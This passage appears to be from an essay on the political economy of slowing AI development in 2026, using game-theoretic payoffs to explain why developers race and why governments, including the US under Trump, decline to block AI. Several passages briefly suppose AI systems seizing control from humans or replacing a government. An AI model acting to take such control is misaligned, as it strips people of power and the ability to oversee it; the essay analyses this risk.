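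The US government had already shown that it could hold back particular models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The signatories complained that nobody could slow all the leading developers together.

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no developer can slow down alone without losing out. Suppose five similar developers each value their ordinary stake in the world at 100 and their share of AI profits at 10. They believe that if all five race, there is a 20 per cent chance that humans lose everything. Racing is then worth 88 to each on average. A developer that stopped alone might reduce the danger to 19 per cent, but it would give up its profits and be left with 81. If all five stopped,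 each would have 100. But a developer that secretly carried on while the others stopped, at a risk of only 5 per cent, could expect 104.5.

Aristocrats who wanted to stop industry would have faced a similar problem, because each could gain by leasing land to a mill while the others held out. Mill owners and railway companies did not worry that their own products would weaken them. They expected to gain wealth and influence, and many did. AI developers have mixed interests, because they stand to profit as owners if humans keep control but would lose along with everyone else if AI systems took it. That risk is probably why so many of them signed a letter warning about their own technology.

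A less flattering explanation, suggested by Krusell and Ríos-Rull's model, is that a rule slowing everyone equally would leave today's leading companies in front. Anthropic had also called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's model. Such a crackdown would make it harder for rivals to catch up. A company can sincerely fear AI and also want to protect its lead, so we can't tell from the letter alone which motive is stronger.

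Amodei went further in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and finally cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with him and promised to match that commitment. The later two steps, which would slow development, require rivals or governments to join.

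The US president, Donald Trump, refused, saying in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported, and promising never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it doesn't remove any developer's reason to race.

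Trump's position is roughly what Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts for a government that faces both elections and a powerful foreign rival. Blocking AI looks dangerous if China would keep developing it. An agreement with China would reduce that danger. On 25 September the US government announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other, but neither measure limits what either country may build.

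However, the theory assumes that a new technology makes a country safer from outsiders, and that the ruler's other enemies are people. AGI might protect a government from China and then replace the government itself. In the earlier example with a foreign threat, blocking is worth 80 to the ruler, and adopting is worth 150 multiplied by the chance of keeping power, so the ruler does better by blocking if that chance is below about 53 per cent, even with the foreign threat. Nicholas I thought he knew who would overthrow him, but a president who regards AI systems as tools belonging to American companies will not count them as challengers, and will put the chance of keeping power much higher than Yudkowsky or Soares would.

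Companies have continued to take smaller steps on their own, as OpenAI did when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also gave outside evaluators access in November, which seems to partly fulfil the promise Altman made in September.
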